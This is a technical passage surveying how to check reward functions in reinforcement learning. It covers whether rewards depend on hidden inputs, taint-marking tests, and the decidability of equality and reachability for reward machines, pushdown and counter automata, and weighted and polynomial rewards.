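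R(o, h) = R(o, h′) for all o, h and h′.

A reward can fail this test for a good reason. In simulation, reward code often reads an object's exact position, while the robot has only a camera. But then nobody can recompute the reward from the robot's observations, which makes an unexpected reward much harder to explain.

### Why it takes two runs

Refuting the claim that a reward depends only on the observed state takes two runs with the same o, different values of h and different rewards. One run is not enough, because a program that returns 1 on (o, h) might return 1 for every other h too. By contrast, a single reward of 12 refutes the claim that the reward never exceeds 10.

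Computer security has studied this kind of property for decades. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each user some output. One group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if deleting all of G's commands never changes what anyone in G′ sees. In symbols,

output(w, u) = output(w without G's commands, u)

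for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the usual way to prove noninterference for a program, which is to show that an attacker can't see any difference between two executions that differ only in their secret input. If h is the secret input and the reward is the visible output, this is the observed-state property.

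Confidentiality can matter for rewards too, since an agent whose reward depends on h can learn about h from that reward. Reviewers are more often concerned with integrity, which means keeping out information from the wrong source. Sabelfeld and Myers, following Biba, treat integrity as the dual of confidentiality, which keeps information from reaching the wrong destination.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of properties that concern a set of runs instead of each run separately. A property is k-safety if, whenever it is false, at most k finite runs are enough to refute it. Refuting a bound on the reward takes one run, and refuting the observed-state property takes two. Some properties need more runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, it may take k runs to catch a violation.

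They also proved that checking a k-safety property of one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running together. For a reward program, the two copies look like this:

```
def differs(o, h1, h2):
    return 1 if R(o, h1) != R(o, h2) else 0
```

The reward depends only on the observed state exactly when `differs` never returns 1, so a tool that can prove bounds can prove this too. It only needs to check that R(o, h) equals R(o, h₀) for one fixed h₀ and every h, since all the rewards for o then equal each other. With 20 hidden bits, that means about a million comparisons for each o instead of half a trillion.

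### Tables

For a tabular reward, a checker groups the rows by o and compares the rewards within each group. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table. Its camera shows where the cup is, but only the simulator records whether the cup has cracked.

| Observed | Hidden | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| cup on table | intact | 1 |
| cup on table | cracked | 1 |
| cup on floor | intact | 0 |
| cup on floor | cracked | −1 |

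The two "floor" rows have different rewards, so this reward depends on something the robot can't see. The checker needs only one pass through the rows, because it can store the first reward it finds for each o and compare later rewards with it.

As with the earlier questions, the result depends on whether the checker includes rows that can't occur. If cups never crack in this simulator, each group has only one possible row and the reward passes, but only for this simulator. The definition above is stricter because it covers every h, so a reward that meets it will also pass in a simulator where cups do crack.

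When h has several parts, a reviewer will want to know which ones affect the reward. Cousot (2019), in *Abstract Semantic Dependency*, notes that a pure function depends on a parameter if and only if changing that parameter alone changes the result. If every combination of values is allowed, testing each part separately will detect any dependence on h, because h can be changed to h′ one part at a time, and if the reward is different at the end, at least one of those changes must have altered it. The argument fails if some combinations can't occur. For example, if two hidden flags always have the same value, no possible pair of rows differs in just one of them, yet the reward may still depend on both.

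### Reward machines

A reward machine's hidden input is its own state, which stores the information from earlier steps that affects the reward. Xu and colleagues call a reward Markovian if it is equal for any two histories that end in the same transition. This is the observed-state property with the earlier history as h.

To check it, search the product MDP. For every reachable pair ⟨s, u⟩ and every possible move to a next state s′, add the machine's output to a list for the transition (s, a, s′). The reward depends on history exactly when some list contains two different numbers. For the key-and-door machine, the lists are:

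| Move | Output without the key | Output with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Middle to left | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to door | 0 | 1 |
| Left to middle | cannot occur | 0 |
| Left, into the wall | cannot occur | 0 |
| Door to middle | 0 | cannot occur |
| Door, into the wall | 0 | cannot occur |

Only the move from the middle to the door can earn two different rewards. A robot that goes right immediately earns 0 for that move, and one that goes left, right, right earns 1.

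Adding "has key" to the observation removes the dependence by splitting that row into two, each with one output. This works for any reward machine if the agent can observe both the machine's state and the environment's, because the transition determines the label, and the label and the machine state determine the reward. Similarly, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states that when agents see only part of the environment, adding the state of a "perfect" reward machine to the observation makes the environment Markovian.

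The reward can be made predictable without adding the machine's full state to the observation. In the patrol task with rooms A, B, C and D, suppose the robot earns 1 only for reaching D after the other three. The machine has four states, but adding a single flag that means "D is next" is enough to determine every reward. The flag isn't enough for choosing actions, because when it is off it doesn't indicate whether the robot should go to A, B or C.

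According to Shehab and colleagues, an agent may need memory because it sees only part of the environment or because its task has stages. The example with the key involves stages, which the robot can track by remembering its own moves. But if the cup cracks without any visible sign, past camera images won't reveal it, and the designer has to add a sensor or change the reward.

If a reward machine depends on history, short tests can show it. By the same argument as for comparing two machines, there are two histories, each at most |S| × |U| steps long, that end in the same transition but give different rewards. In the corridor, that limit is 6, and the histories above have lengths 1 and 3.

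This question is easier than many in computer security because the two histories don't have to match before their last step. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* deals with a family of noninterference properties that are decidable for finite-state systems but undecidable once the system has a stack. The observed-state question stays decidable for pushdown reward machines in a finite environment, because an algorithm can compute which combinations of environment state, machine state and top stack symbol are reachable.

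*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) gives a method for inferring a reward machine from recorded runs when the machine itself isn't available. Two recorded steps form a reward conflict if they have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. The method looks for the smallest reward machine that explains every conflict. It starts with two machine states, uses integer linear programming to assign one of them to each moment in the record, and adds another state if no assignment works. Two states are enough for the corridor.

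A record without conflicts is weak evidence that the reward depends only on the observed state, because the robot may never have picked up the key. If two runs start with the same transition but get different rewards for it, no reward machine can explain the conflict, however many states it has, because every run begins in the same machine state and the output is deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to rewards that involve chance.

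### Reward programs

For programs, let h be a whole number, such as a count of clock ticks or the length of a log file, and use the step-limited halting test:

```
def R(o, h):
    return halted_by(h)
```

The reward R(o, h) is 1 if M halts within h steps and 0 otherwise. M takes at least one step, so R(o, 0) = 0. If M halts after k steps, then R(o, k) = 1, so the reward depends on h. If M never halts, the reward is 0 everywhere. The reward therefore depends on h if and only if M halts.

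This program ignores o, so the question is undecidable even with a single possible observation. It is also undecidable with a single hidden bit h, if the observation can be arbitrarily large. With `return h * halted_by(o)`, the reward is always 0 when h is 0. When h is 1, the reward is 1 for some o if and only if M halts.

For always-halting programs, the property is Π1-complete. It is in Π1 because a checker can test any o, h and h′ by running the program twice, and the reduction shows it is as hard as deciding whether a machine runs forever. For loop-free code on fixed-width numbers, detecting dependence on h is NP-complete, like the earlier question of whether such code can return 1. The proof replaces `halted_by(o)` with a logical formula in the bits of o.

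If R returns 0 for one value of h and never returns for another, we have to decide whether that counts as a difference. Cousot describes a similar choice for program points that only some runs reach, where security researchers often count a missing value as an observation and compiler writers usually don't. If only returned values count, the property stays in Π1, because two finished runs can refute it.

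If hanging counts as a difference, the property is Π2-complete, like equality between two programs that may hang. It is no harder than that equality problem because it holds exactly when R(o, h) and R(o, h′) are equal as functions of o, h and h′. It is as hard because checking whether a program f halts on every input reduces to it. Suppose R returns 0 immediately when h = 0, and otherwise runs f on h − 1 and then returns 0. The reward is then the same for every h exactly when f halts on every input.

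### Mentioning the clock and depending on it

The expression `quality + 0 * clock` mentions the clock, but its value doesn't depend on the clock. As we saw earlier, whether a program's behaviour depends on the clock is undecidable, but a textual test can look for any path by which the clock might affect the result.

Following the data alone isn't enough:

```
def reward(o, clock):
    late = clock > 100
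    bonus = 0
    if late:
        bonus = 1
    return o + bonus
```

Information about the clock reaches `bonus` through the choice of branch, although no line copies the clock into `bonus`. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow such as `bonus = clock`.

A textual test can handle both by marking variables:

1. Mark every hidden input.
2. Mark any variable that the program computes from a marked one.
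3. Mark any variable that the program assigns inside a branch or loop whose condition uses a marked variable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new gets a mark. Report a possible dependence if the return value uses a marked variable, or if a marked condition can decide which `return` the program reaches.

In the example, the marks spread from `clock` to `late`, then to `bonus` and the return value. The procedure always stops because each round marks at least one more variable and the program has only finitely many.

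The procedure also never misses a dependence in a program that always halts. Suppose the program runs twice with the same o and different values of h. At first, the runs differ only in the hidden inputs, which are marked. A difference can then spread only through a calculation that uses a marked variable or a branch that only one run takes, and the procedure marks the variables set by either. Unmarked variables therefore have the same values in both runs.

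The test has to look at branches that a run doesn't take. When the clock reads 50, the program skips `bonus = 1`, so a monitor that marks variables only when the program assigns them would leave `bonus` unmarked, even though seeing that `bonus` is still 0 reveals that the clock reads 100 or less. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a monitor can avoid this mistake by treating everything after the branch as secret, but the marks then spread to results that don't need them, a problem they call "label creep".

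The textual test raises false alarms instead. If `bonus = 1` became `bonus = 0` in the example, the reward would no longer depend on the clock, but the marks would be the same. Cousot gives another case: after `y = x` and then `y = y - x`, the value of y is always 0, although each line taken separately passes information from x to y. Combining the test with an analysis that tracks linear equations removes this alarm, and a rule that simplifies `0 * clock` to 0 removes the first one. No improvement can remove every false alarm without missing a real dependence, because the resulting test would compute dependency exactly, and, as Cousot points out, Rice's theorem rules that out.

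Experiments never raise a false alarm if the tester controls every input, but they can miss a rare trigger. If a reward changes only when a 32-bit clock has one particular value, a tester who tries a million random pairs of readings has about a 0.05% chance of finding it.

For a large batch of reward programs, it makes sense to run the textual test first. It clears the programs in which no hidden input can reach the result, and people can then review the rest. The test must follow every function that the program calls. This can be difficult in Python, because a program can build code as text and run it with `eval`. A conservative tool rejects such programs or treats their results as marked.

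### Restricting what the reward can read

A designer can avoid the undecidable question by running the reward function with o as its only input. An existing program with two inputs needs only a wrapper that fixes the hidden one:

```
def restricted(o):
    return R(o, h0)
```

If R always halts and reads only its two arguments, the new reward depends only on o. It equals the old reward everywhere exactly when the old reward already depended only on o.

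If the old reward depended on h, the wrapper can make it faulty. In the corridor, fixing the hidden input at "no key" or "has key" reproduces one of the two faulty tables that depended only on the robot's cell. The designer should then add the hidden information to the observation.

The wrapper also relies on R having no other inputs, and in an ordinary language the parameter list doesn't guarantee this:

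```
calls = 0

def reward(o):
    global calls
    calls = calls + 1
    return 1 if calls > 1000 else 0
```

This function has one parameter, but its result depends on how many times the training code has called it. There are several such routes, and each needs its own remedy:

| Hidden input | How it affects the reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Global variables | Earlier calls leave values behind | Start a fresh process for each call |
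| Files | Another program, or the agent, changes a file that the reward reads | Block the file system, or allow only fixed, read-only files |
| System time | The same observation earns more in the afternoon | Block the clock, or make it always return the same time |
| Unseeded randomness | Two calls draw different numbers | Use a fixed seed, or compute the seed from o |

A reward can also depend on more than the observed state in less obvious ways. If o is an object in the simulator's memory, it may contain a reference to the simulator, and the reward can then read the simulator's full state through `o.env`. Passing o as plain numbers and text prevents this. Python also randomises the hashes of strings each time it starts, so a program that loops over a set of strings may visit them in a different order on each run unless someone fixes the hash seed.

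Cousot's definition of dependency deliberately excludes differences in running time. This is reasonable for a reward, because the agent receives the number and not the time it took to compute. The exception is a reward function with a time-out in seconds, because the clock is then one of its inputs.

Some designers want a random reward. If the random draw is part of h, every such reward fails the test, so they need a weaker property. A suitable requirement is that, for each o, every reward has the same probability whatever the rest of h is. Running the program with o and a fresh random number as its only inputs meets this requirement, provided the random number is independent of everything else in h. Requiring only that the set of possible rewards be the same for every h isn't enough, because the probabilities can still differ. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or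 the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the bit is, but if the system picks each option with probability 1/3, it outputs 1 with probability 2/3 when the bit is 1 and only 1/3 when the bit is 0.

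## Reward languages between finite-state machines and general code

The checking procedures for all five questions work on reward machines and fail on general code. Several reward languages lie between the two. Designers use them when a task needs counting or memory with no fixed size, but they still want to be able to analyse the reward function.

Two simpler problems help locate the point where the decision procedures stop working. The equality problem is whether two rewards give the same number on every history, and the reachability problem is whether some history earns a particular reward m. Searching the product MDP decides both for a reward machine in a finite environment, but both are undecidable for programs that always halt. For some languages in between, only one of the two is decidable.

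### A stack

The pushdown reward machines of Varricchione and colleagues have a finite set of states and a stack of symbols that can grow without limit. The machine can read only the top symbol. That symbol, the machine's state and the incoming label determine the reward, the next state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one.

In their maze task, an agent must find a treasure and then return to the exit by the same route. On the way to the treasure, the machine puts each move on the stack. If the agent reaches the treasure by going up, up, right, then "right" is on top of the stack, with two "up" symbols below it. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes, so only left, down, down earns the reward. A finite-state machine would need a separate state for every possible route.

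The stack can make the product MDP infinite, but reachability is still decidable. Let a state mean an environment state together with a machine state, and split the machine's moves into steps that push one symbol, pop one symbol or leave the stack alone. The algorithm marks pairs (p, q) such that the system can get from p to q and end with the stack it started with, without ever touching the symbols that were already there:

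1. Mark (p, p) for every state p, and (p, q) for every step from p to q that leaves the stack alone.
2. If (p, q) and (q, r) have marks, mark (p, r).
3. If a step from p to p′ pushes X, the pair (p′, q′) has a mark, and a step from q′ to q pops X, mark (p, q).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new gets a mark.

There are only finitely many pairs, so the marking stops. The agent can be in state q with X on top of the stack exactly when it can reach some state p from which a step pushes X and leads to a state p′ with (p′, q) marked. The reward doesn't depend on anything deeper in the stack, so these combinations of state and top symbol are enough to find every reward the agent can earn.

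For a fixed set of stack symbols, the standard algorithms for pushdown reachability take time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that no multitape Turing machine can solve the problem in time N^(2−ε) for any ε > 0, where N is the size of the input. Researchers had studied the problem since the 1960s without proving that it takes more than linear time.

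Equality is much harder to check. For two ordinary reward machines, the checker ran both side by side as one joint machine. Doing this with two pushdown machines produces a joint machine with two stacks. Such a machine can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape to the left of the head on one stack and the tape to the right on the other.

Some questions about pairs of pushdown rewards are undecidable. Suppose the labels encode a run of a Turing machine M on input w as a series of snapshots, with every second snapshot written backwards. One reward machine uses its stack to check the second snapshot against the first, the fourth against the third, and so on. Another checks the third against the second, the fifth against the fourth, and so on. Each gives a reward of 1 at the end of a history that passes its own checks and finishes with M halted, and 0 otherwise. Some history gets 1 from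 both machines exactly when M halts on w. If R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards, then R₁ ≤ 1 − R₂ on every history exactly when M doesn't halt on w, so no algorithm can decide whether one pushdown reward is always at most as large as another.

Yet equality is decidable. Géraud Sénizergues proved in the late 1990s that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same sequences, and he won the 2002 Gödel Prize for the proof (Jančar, 2010, *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*). The result extends to rewards by converting them to automata over label–reward pairs, as Xu and colleagues did for ordinary reward machines. Including the environment's state in each automaton limits the comparison to histories that can occur.

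It is far from clear how long it takes to decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata are equivalent. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018), the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and the best known upper bound is a tower of exponents whose height grows with the input. For nondeterministic pushdown automata, equivalence is undecidable.

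Varricchione and colleagues also ask how much of the stack the agent needs to see. With four symbols and at most 20 of them on the stack, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, so a policy that reads the whole stack needs an enormous table. A policy that reads only the top symbol has five cases, counting the empty stack. The top symbol is enough in the maze because it determines the next move home.

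They prove that the top k symbols are enough if any two product states that differ only below those symbols have the same value and the same optimal actions. Checking this directly would mean comparing infinitely many states, so they limit the height of the stack, for example to the length of an episode, and check the resulting finite MDP. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since it would be enough for the states to share an optimal action. If the maze gives reward only at the exit and γ is below 1, a taller stack means a longer walk back to the exit and a lower value, so the condition fails even though the agent needs only the top symbol.

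### Counters

In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters instead of a stack. A counter holds a whole number from 0 upwards. Each move depends on the automaton's state, the incoming label and which counters are zero, and it adds a fixed positive or negative number to each counter.

In Bester and colleagues' example task, an agent has to observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it observed A. The automaton needs only one counter, which goes up by 1 for each A and down by 1 for each C. When the counter gets back to 0, the automaton gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. On A, A, B, C, C, the counter's values are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. No reward machine can handle this task for every number of As. Bester and colleagues also show that language models can produce such automata from a description of the task in ordinary English.

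A single counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, so the reachability algorithm for stacks also works here. Equality is far easier to decide than for general stacks. *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (2013) proves that any two inequivalent automata differ on some sequence whose length is at most polynomial in their sizes. This puts the problem in NL, a class within polynomial time, so the comparison is practical, which may not be true for general stacks.

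With two counters, these questions become undecidable again, because Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters can simulate any program. The main idea is to store a stack as a number. The stack's symbols become binary digits after a leading 1, with the top symbol last. For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1101 in binary, which is 13.

- To push a 0, double the number: 13 becomes 26, or 11010. To push a 1, double it and add 1.
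- To pop a symbol, halve the number. The remainder is the symbol that was on top, so 26 gives 13 with remainder 0.

The automaton can only add and subtract fixed numbers, but with a second counter it can also double and halve. To double, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second until the first is 0, then moves the total back. To halve, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter until it is 0, adding 1 to the second on every other subtraction. The remainder is 1 if the number of subtractions was odd and 0 if it was even, and the automaton can store it in one bit of its finite state.

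Two counters are therefore enough for one stack, with one holding its contents and the other serving as working space for changing them. A Turing machine's tape needs two stacks, which can share the working counter, so it needs three counters in total. Minsky's last step reduces three counters to two by storing their values x, y and z in one counter as 2ˣ · 3ʸ · 5ᶻ and using the second as working space. If the first counter holds 2² · 3¹ · 5⁰ = 12, then adding 1 to y means multiplying by 3, which gives 36. To test whether y is 0, the automaton checks whether the number is divisible by 3.

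When this automaton runs in the earlier one-state environment, where the only action is "wait", each step carries out one instruction of the simulation of M. The reward is 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. Some history earns 1 if and only if M halts, so reachability is undecidable. The reward equals the constant 0 if and only if M runs forever, so equality is undecidable too.

Bester and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting episode length. If the automaton makes one move per step and changes each counter by at most 1, no counter can exceed 100 in a 100-step episode. Two counters then have at most 101² = 10,201 combinations of values, so the product MDP is finite. The limit also rules out most of the stack encoding, because encoding a stack of 100 symbols takes a number of at least 2¹⁰⁰.

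Stored data can have the same effect as counters. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build reward machines on a language for checking the behaviour of running software. One of their specifications requires an agent that moves north by some distance y to move south by the same distance next. The machine has to store y, so it has infinitely many states if y has no limit. If an agent on a grid can move at most 14 cells, y has only 14 possible values, and the usual search works.

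### Weights that combine by minimum and addition

A weighted automaton assigns a number to a whole history, such as a score at the end of an episode. In the min-plus version, each transition has an integer weight, and a nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same label. A run follows one of them at each step and adds up the weights. The score of a history is the lowest total among its runs.

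Suppose a robot puts bolts and nuts into a box and earns 1 for every complete pair. The score is the smaller of the number of bolts and the number of nuts. A two-state automaton can compute it, since one run can stay in the first state and count bolts while another stays in the second and counts nuts. *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) uses the same function as its first example, with the letters a and b in place of bolts and nuts.

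Daniel Krob proved in the 1990s that comparing two such automata is undecidable, by a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give a more direct proof from two-counter machines in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*. In their proof, the labels are the machine's instructions, and a history is a proposed record of the machine's execution. The automaton has a separate run for each way the record could be wrong, and taking the minimum over these runs finds any error.

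The important part is checking the counters, which the automaton can't store. Let d be the number of increments minus the number of decrements of a counter up to some point in the record.

- If the record treats the counter as zero there, one run has total 1 + d and another 1 − d. Both are 1 if d = 0, and otherwise one of them is 0 or less.
- If the record treats the counter as positive, a run has total d, which is at least 1 only if the record is right.
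- A further run checks the order of the instructions and that the record ends with the machine halting. Its total is 1 if they are correct and 0 if not.

A history therefore scores 1 if it is a true record of a halting run, and 0 or less otherwise. It is undecidable whether any history scores exactly 1, and also whether two automata give every history the same score. To see the second, add to the automaton A one more run that totals 0 on every history. The result is min(A, 0), which equals A exactly when no history scores above 0, which happens exactly when the machine never halts.

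Daviaud, Guillon and Merlet (2016), in *Comparison of max-plus automata and joint spectral radius of tropical matrices*, study automata whose score is the highest total instead of the lowest. They prove that comparing such an automaton with the constant 0 is undecidable even for automata with 553 states and six labels. By their rough count, Krob's proof would have needed about 8,700 states, using a single equation of degree 4 in 58 unknowns that can represent all others. The problem is also undecidable if every weight is 1 or −1.

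A shortest-path algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some history scores below a threshold, because a history does so exactly when at least one of its runs does. It is undecidable whether some history scores above a threshold, because every run on that history has to score above it. A reviewer who worries about unexpectedly high rewards faces the undecidable problem.

If the automaton is deterministic, each history has at most one run, and the score is the undiscounted total from an ordinary reward machine. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman show that comparing two deterministic automata takes polynomial time. If only one of the two is deterministic, the comparison is PSPACE-complete but still decidable. Deciding whether a deterministic automaton can reach an exact score m is NP-complete. Suppose step i offers a choice between "take", which earns wᵢ, and "skip", which earns 0. Reaching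 exactly m requires choosing some of the numbers wᵢ that add up to m, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

It would therefore help to know whether a given automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Mehryar Mohri raised this problem in the 1990s, and it stayed open until Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald proved it decidable in 2025. A deterministic equivalent exists exactly when there is some number B such that a run more than B above the current minimum can never become the minimum later. The bolts-and-nuts automaton has no such B. After n bolts, the run counting bolts is n above the run counting nuts, but it becomes the minimum after the next n + 1 nuts. A deterministic machine would have to store n, which can be arbitrarily large.

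Their algorithm runs two searches at once. One tries every deterministic automaton and compares it with the original, and the other looks for a finite proof that the gaps grow without limit. One of the searches must succeed, but the argument doesn't bound how long that will take. In *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026), the same researchers replaced the searches with a computable limit on B. The limit is primitive recursive, but it can still be far too large for practical use.

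By contrast, the closely related problem of minimising the number of registers in a deterministic machine is undecidable in general, according to a recent proof reported in *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the Tropical Semiring* (2026). With two registers, for example, such a machine could count the bolts and the nuts separately and output the smaller number. The paper itself deals with automata that have only one label, so the score depends only on the length of the history. Each of these automata is the minimum of finitely many deterministic ones.

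### Weights that combine by addition and multiplication

Weights can instead be rational numbers that multiply along a run, with the score adding up the results of all runs. In matrix form, the score of a history w₁w₂…wₖ is

α · M(w₁) · M(w₂) · … · M(wₖ) · η,

where α is a row of starting weights, each label has its own matrix M, and η is a column of final weights.

Suppose a robot collects water, and its score is the amount in its tank. "Fill" adds 1 litre and "spill" loses half the water. No finite table could list all the possible amounts, but two states are enough if the row of weights is (1, x), where x is the amount of water. The label "fill" changes the row to (1, x + 1), and "spill" changes it to (1, x/2). Starting from (1, 0), the history fill, fill, spill gives x = 1, 2, 1.

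Even so, equality can be checked in polynomial time, a result that goes back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues describe the method in *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for ℚ-Weighted Automata* (2013). Subtracting one automaton from the other gives a single automaton with n states, where n is the sum of their sizes, and the two are equal if its score is always 0. Each history leads to a row of n weights. If every row from histories of one length is a linear combination of rows from shorter histories, the same is true for all greater lengths. At most n rows can be independent, so it is enough to check histories of length n − 1 or less.

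Therefore, if two automata with two states each, like the one for the water tank, differ at all, they differ on some history of at most three labels. The algorithm avoids trying every history by keeping at most n independent rows and extending only those. Kiefer and colleagues also give a faster randomised version that outputs a history on which the automata differ, if there is one.

Reachability is undecidable for the same automata. They can count how often each label occurs, as the water tank counts fills when nothing spills. Putting two automata side by side adds their scores, and running them together with multiplied weights multiplies them. So for any polynomial P with integer coefficients, some automaton gives each history the score P(n₁, n₂, …), where nᵢ is the number of times label i occurs. Deciding whether any history scores 0 is then Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

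The same construction, applied to P², shows that no algorithm can decide whether one score is always at least as high as another. If P has no solution, P² is at least 1 on every history. Mazowiecki's lecture slides *Automata and sequences* add that boundedness is also undecidable here. They also explain why min-plus automata behave differently. A is at most B everywhere exactly when min(A, B) equals A, and a min-plus automaton can compute that minimum, so any method for testing equality could also decide whether A is at most B everywhere.

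### Random rewards

Kiefer and colleagues apply their result to automata in which both the next state and the reward depend on chance. The expected sum of the rewards along a run determines the value of a history. An ordinary weighted automaton can compute this sum using two copies of the states. Each run starts in the first copy and crosses to the second at one transition, whose weight is its probability times its reward. The other transitions have their probabilities as weights. Adding up the weights of all runs gives the expected total because it counts each transition's reward once, weighted by how likely the transition is. An algorithm can therefore decide in polynomial time whether two such automata have the same expected total on every history.

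Rewards with the same expected value can have very different distributions. For example, a fair coin that pays 1 or −1 has the same expected reward as a constant 0. To compare whole distributions, Kiefer and colleagues replace a reward of k with tᵏ, where t is a variable. The expected value is then (t + 1/t)/2 for the coin and 1 for the constant. At t = 2 these are 1.25 and 1, so the distributions differ. Testing randomly chosen values of t gives an efficient algorithm with a small chance of error. Kiefer and colleagues used it to examine whether the running time of an encryption program reveals its secret key.

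*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes reward machines in which each transition outputs a probability distribution, from which the reward is drawn. The label still determines which transition the machine takes. In the paper's example, an agent has to pick up equipment, mine gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices vary. An ordinary reward machine could give a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but it couldn't represent the variation in prices.

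Two such machines are equivalent in expectation if, on every label sequence, their expected rewards agree at each step. They lead to the same optimal policy in any environment, because a policy's expected return depends only on those averages. If the averages are known exactly, checking equivalence is no harder than it is for ordinary reward machines. The check replaces each distribution with its average and searches the product of the two machines for a difference in reward.

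This equivalence doesn't preserve bounds on the reward. A machine that always gives a reward of 1 and a machine that draws its reward uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 have the same average, but only the second can give 1.2. A reviewer who approved the first because it never gives more than 1 would have to check the second separately.

### Formulas without loops

The remaining languages have no memory, only formulas about the current state. Reward machines can also use these formulas as conditions on their transitions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026), the machines read the environment's raw state instead of labels. For example, a robot has to visit one office, then another, then return to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The condition for entering an office might be "2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6", where x and y are the robot's coordinates.

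Krug and Neider require a logic in which an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true for some state and whether it is true for all states. They use linear arithmetic over the real numbers, in which variables can be added and multiplied by constants. Such a logic is needed even to check that a machine is deterministic, because no state may satisfy two conditions that lead to different places. If any environment state can follow any other, equality and reachability are also decidable. The checker builds the joint machine and keeps a transition only if some state satisfies both of its conditions.

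**Polynomials over the integers.** Multiplying variables by each other changes the answer. Let a state consist of three integers, and let the reward be

R(x, y, z) = 1 − (x³ + y³ + z³ − 42)².

A one-line reward program can take three integers and return 1 if their cubes add up to 42, and 0 or less otherwise. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three integers that earn the reward of 1, each with 17 digits. Ordinary testing would not have found them, even though the program returns at once.

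If the brackets can contain any polynomial, deciding whether the reward ever reaches 1 is Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that this problem is undecidable, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. As with other Σ1 questions, a search through the states will find a solution if there is one. Limiting the integers to a fixed size makes the question decidable, with the complexity worked out earlier for loop-free code.

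Equality of two polynomial rewards is easier to decide. Two polynomials agree on all integers only if they have the same coefficients, so an algorithm can multiply out both and compare. It can also compare their values at random states. Kiefer and colleagues use the theorem that if two polynomials of degree d differ, they agree at a random point with probability at most d/K, where K is the number of values available for each variable. For rewards of degree 6 and six million values, this probability is at most one in a million.

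**Polynomials over the real numbers.** If the variables can be any real numbers, reachability becomes decidable. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for some" and "for all". The algorithm removes the variables one at a time. For example, it can replace "for some x, x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent statement b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Once all the variables are gone, a computer can check the remaining statement about particular numbers.

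Boundedness and the question of whether a reward attains its supremum have this form too, so Tarski's algorithm also decides them. Take the reward

R(x, y) = 1 − x² − (xy − 1)².

The reward can't exceed 1, and at x = 1/n, y = n it equals 1 − 1/n², which approaches 1 as n grows. It never reaches 1, because that would require both x = 0 and xy = 1. For general programs, detecting that a reward approaches its upper bound without reaching it was Σ2-complete.

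The answer applies to real numbers and can differ for the fractions that a program stores. For example, the reward 1 − (x² − 2)² reaches 1 only at x = ±√2. Both values are irrational, so a program that uses exact rational arithmetic can return rewards arbitrarily close to 1 but never 1 itself.

**Adding the sine function.** Real variables lose this advantage if the formula may also use sine. The value of sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer, so a formula can force real variables to behave like integers:

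R(x, y, z) = 1 − (x³ + y³ + z³ − 42)² − sin²(πx) − sin²(πy) − sin²(πz).

This reward is 1 only at integer solutions, so reachability is again as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem. Daniel Richardson published undecidability results of this kind in 1968. If the language also includes the absolute value function, even whether two rewards are equal is undecidable. The proof multiplies the sine terms by factors that grow with the variables, which gives an expression F that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has an integer solution. The reward |F| − F is then 0 everywhere exactly when the equation has no integer solution.

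Robot rewards often include sines because they depend on joint angles. These proofs rely on sine having infinitely many zeros, so they don't apply to a joint limited to one full turn, where sine has only a few.

### Equality and reachability by language

In the table, the environment is finite for the machines with labels, and episode length and the size of numbers have no limit. For weighted automata, "reachability" means that some history has a score of exactly m.

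| Language | Example task | Equality | Reachability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Key and door | Decidable | Decidable | Xu and colleagues; Toro Icarte and colleagues |
| Symbolic reward machine, if any state can follow any other | Visit two offices and return | Decidable | Decidable | Krug and Neider |
| Stochastic reward machine | Sell ore at varying prices | Decidable in expectation | Decidable for expected rewards | *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* |
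| One counter | As many Cs as As | Decidable (NL-complete) | Decidable | Bester and colleagues; *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* |
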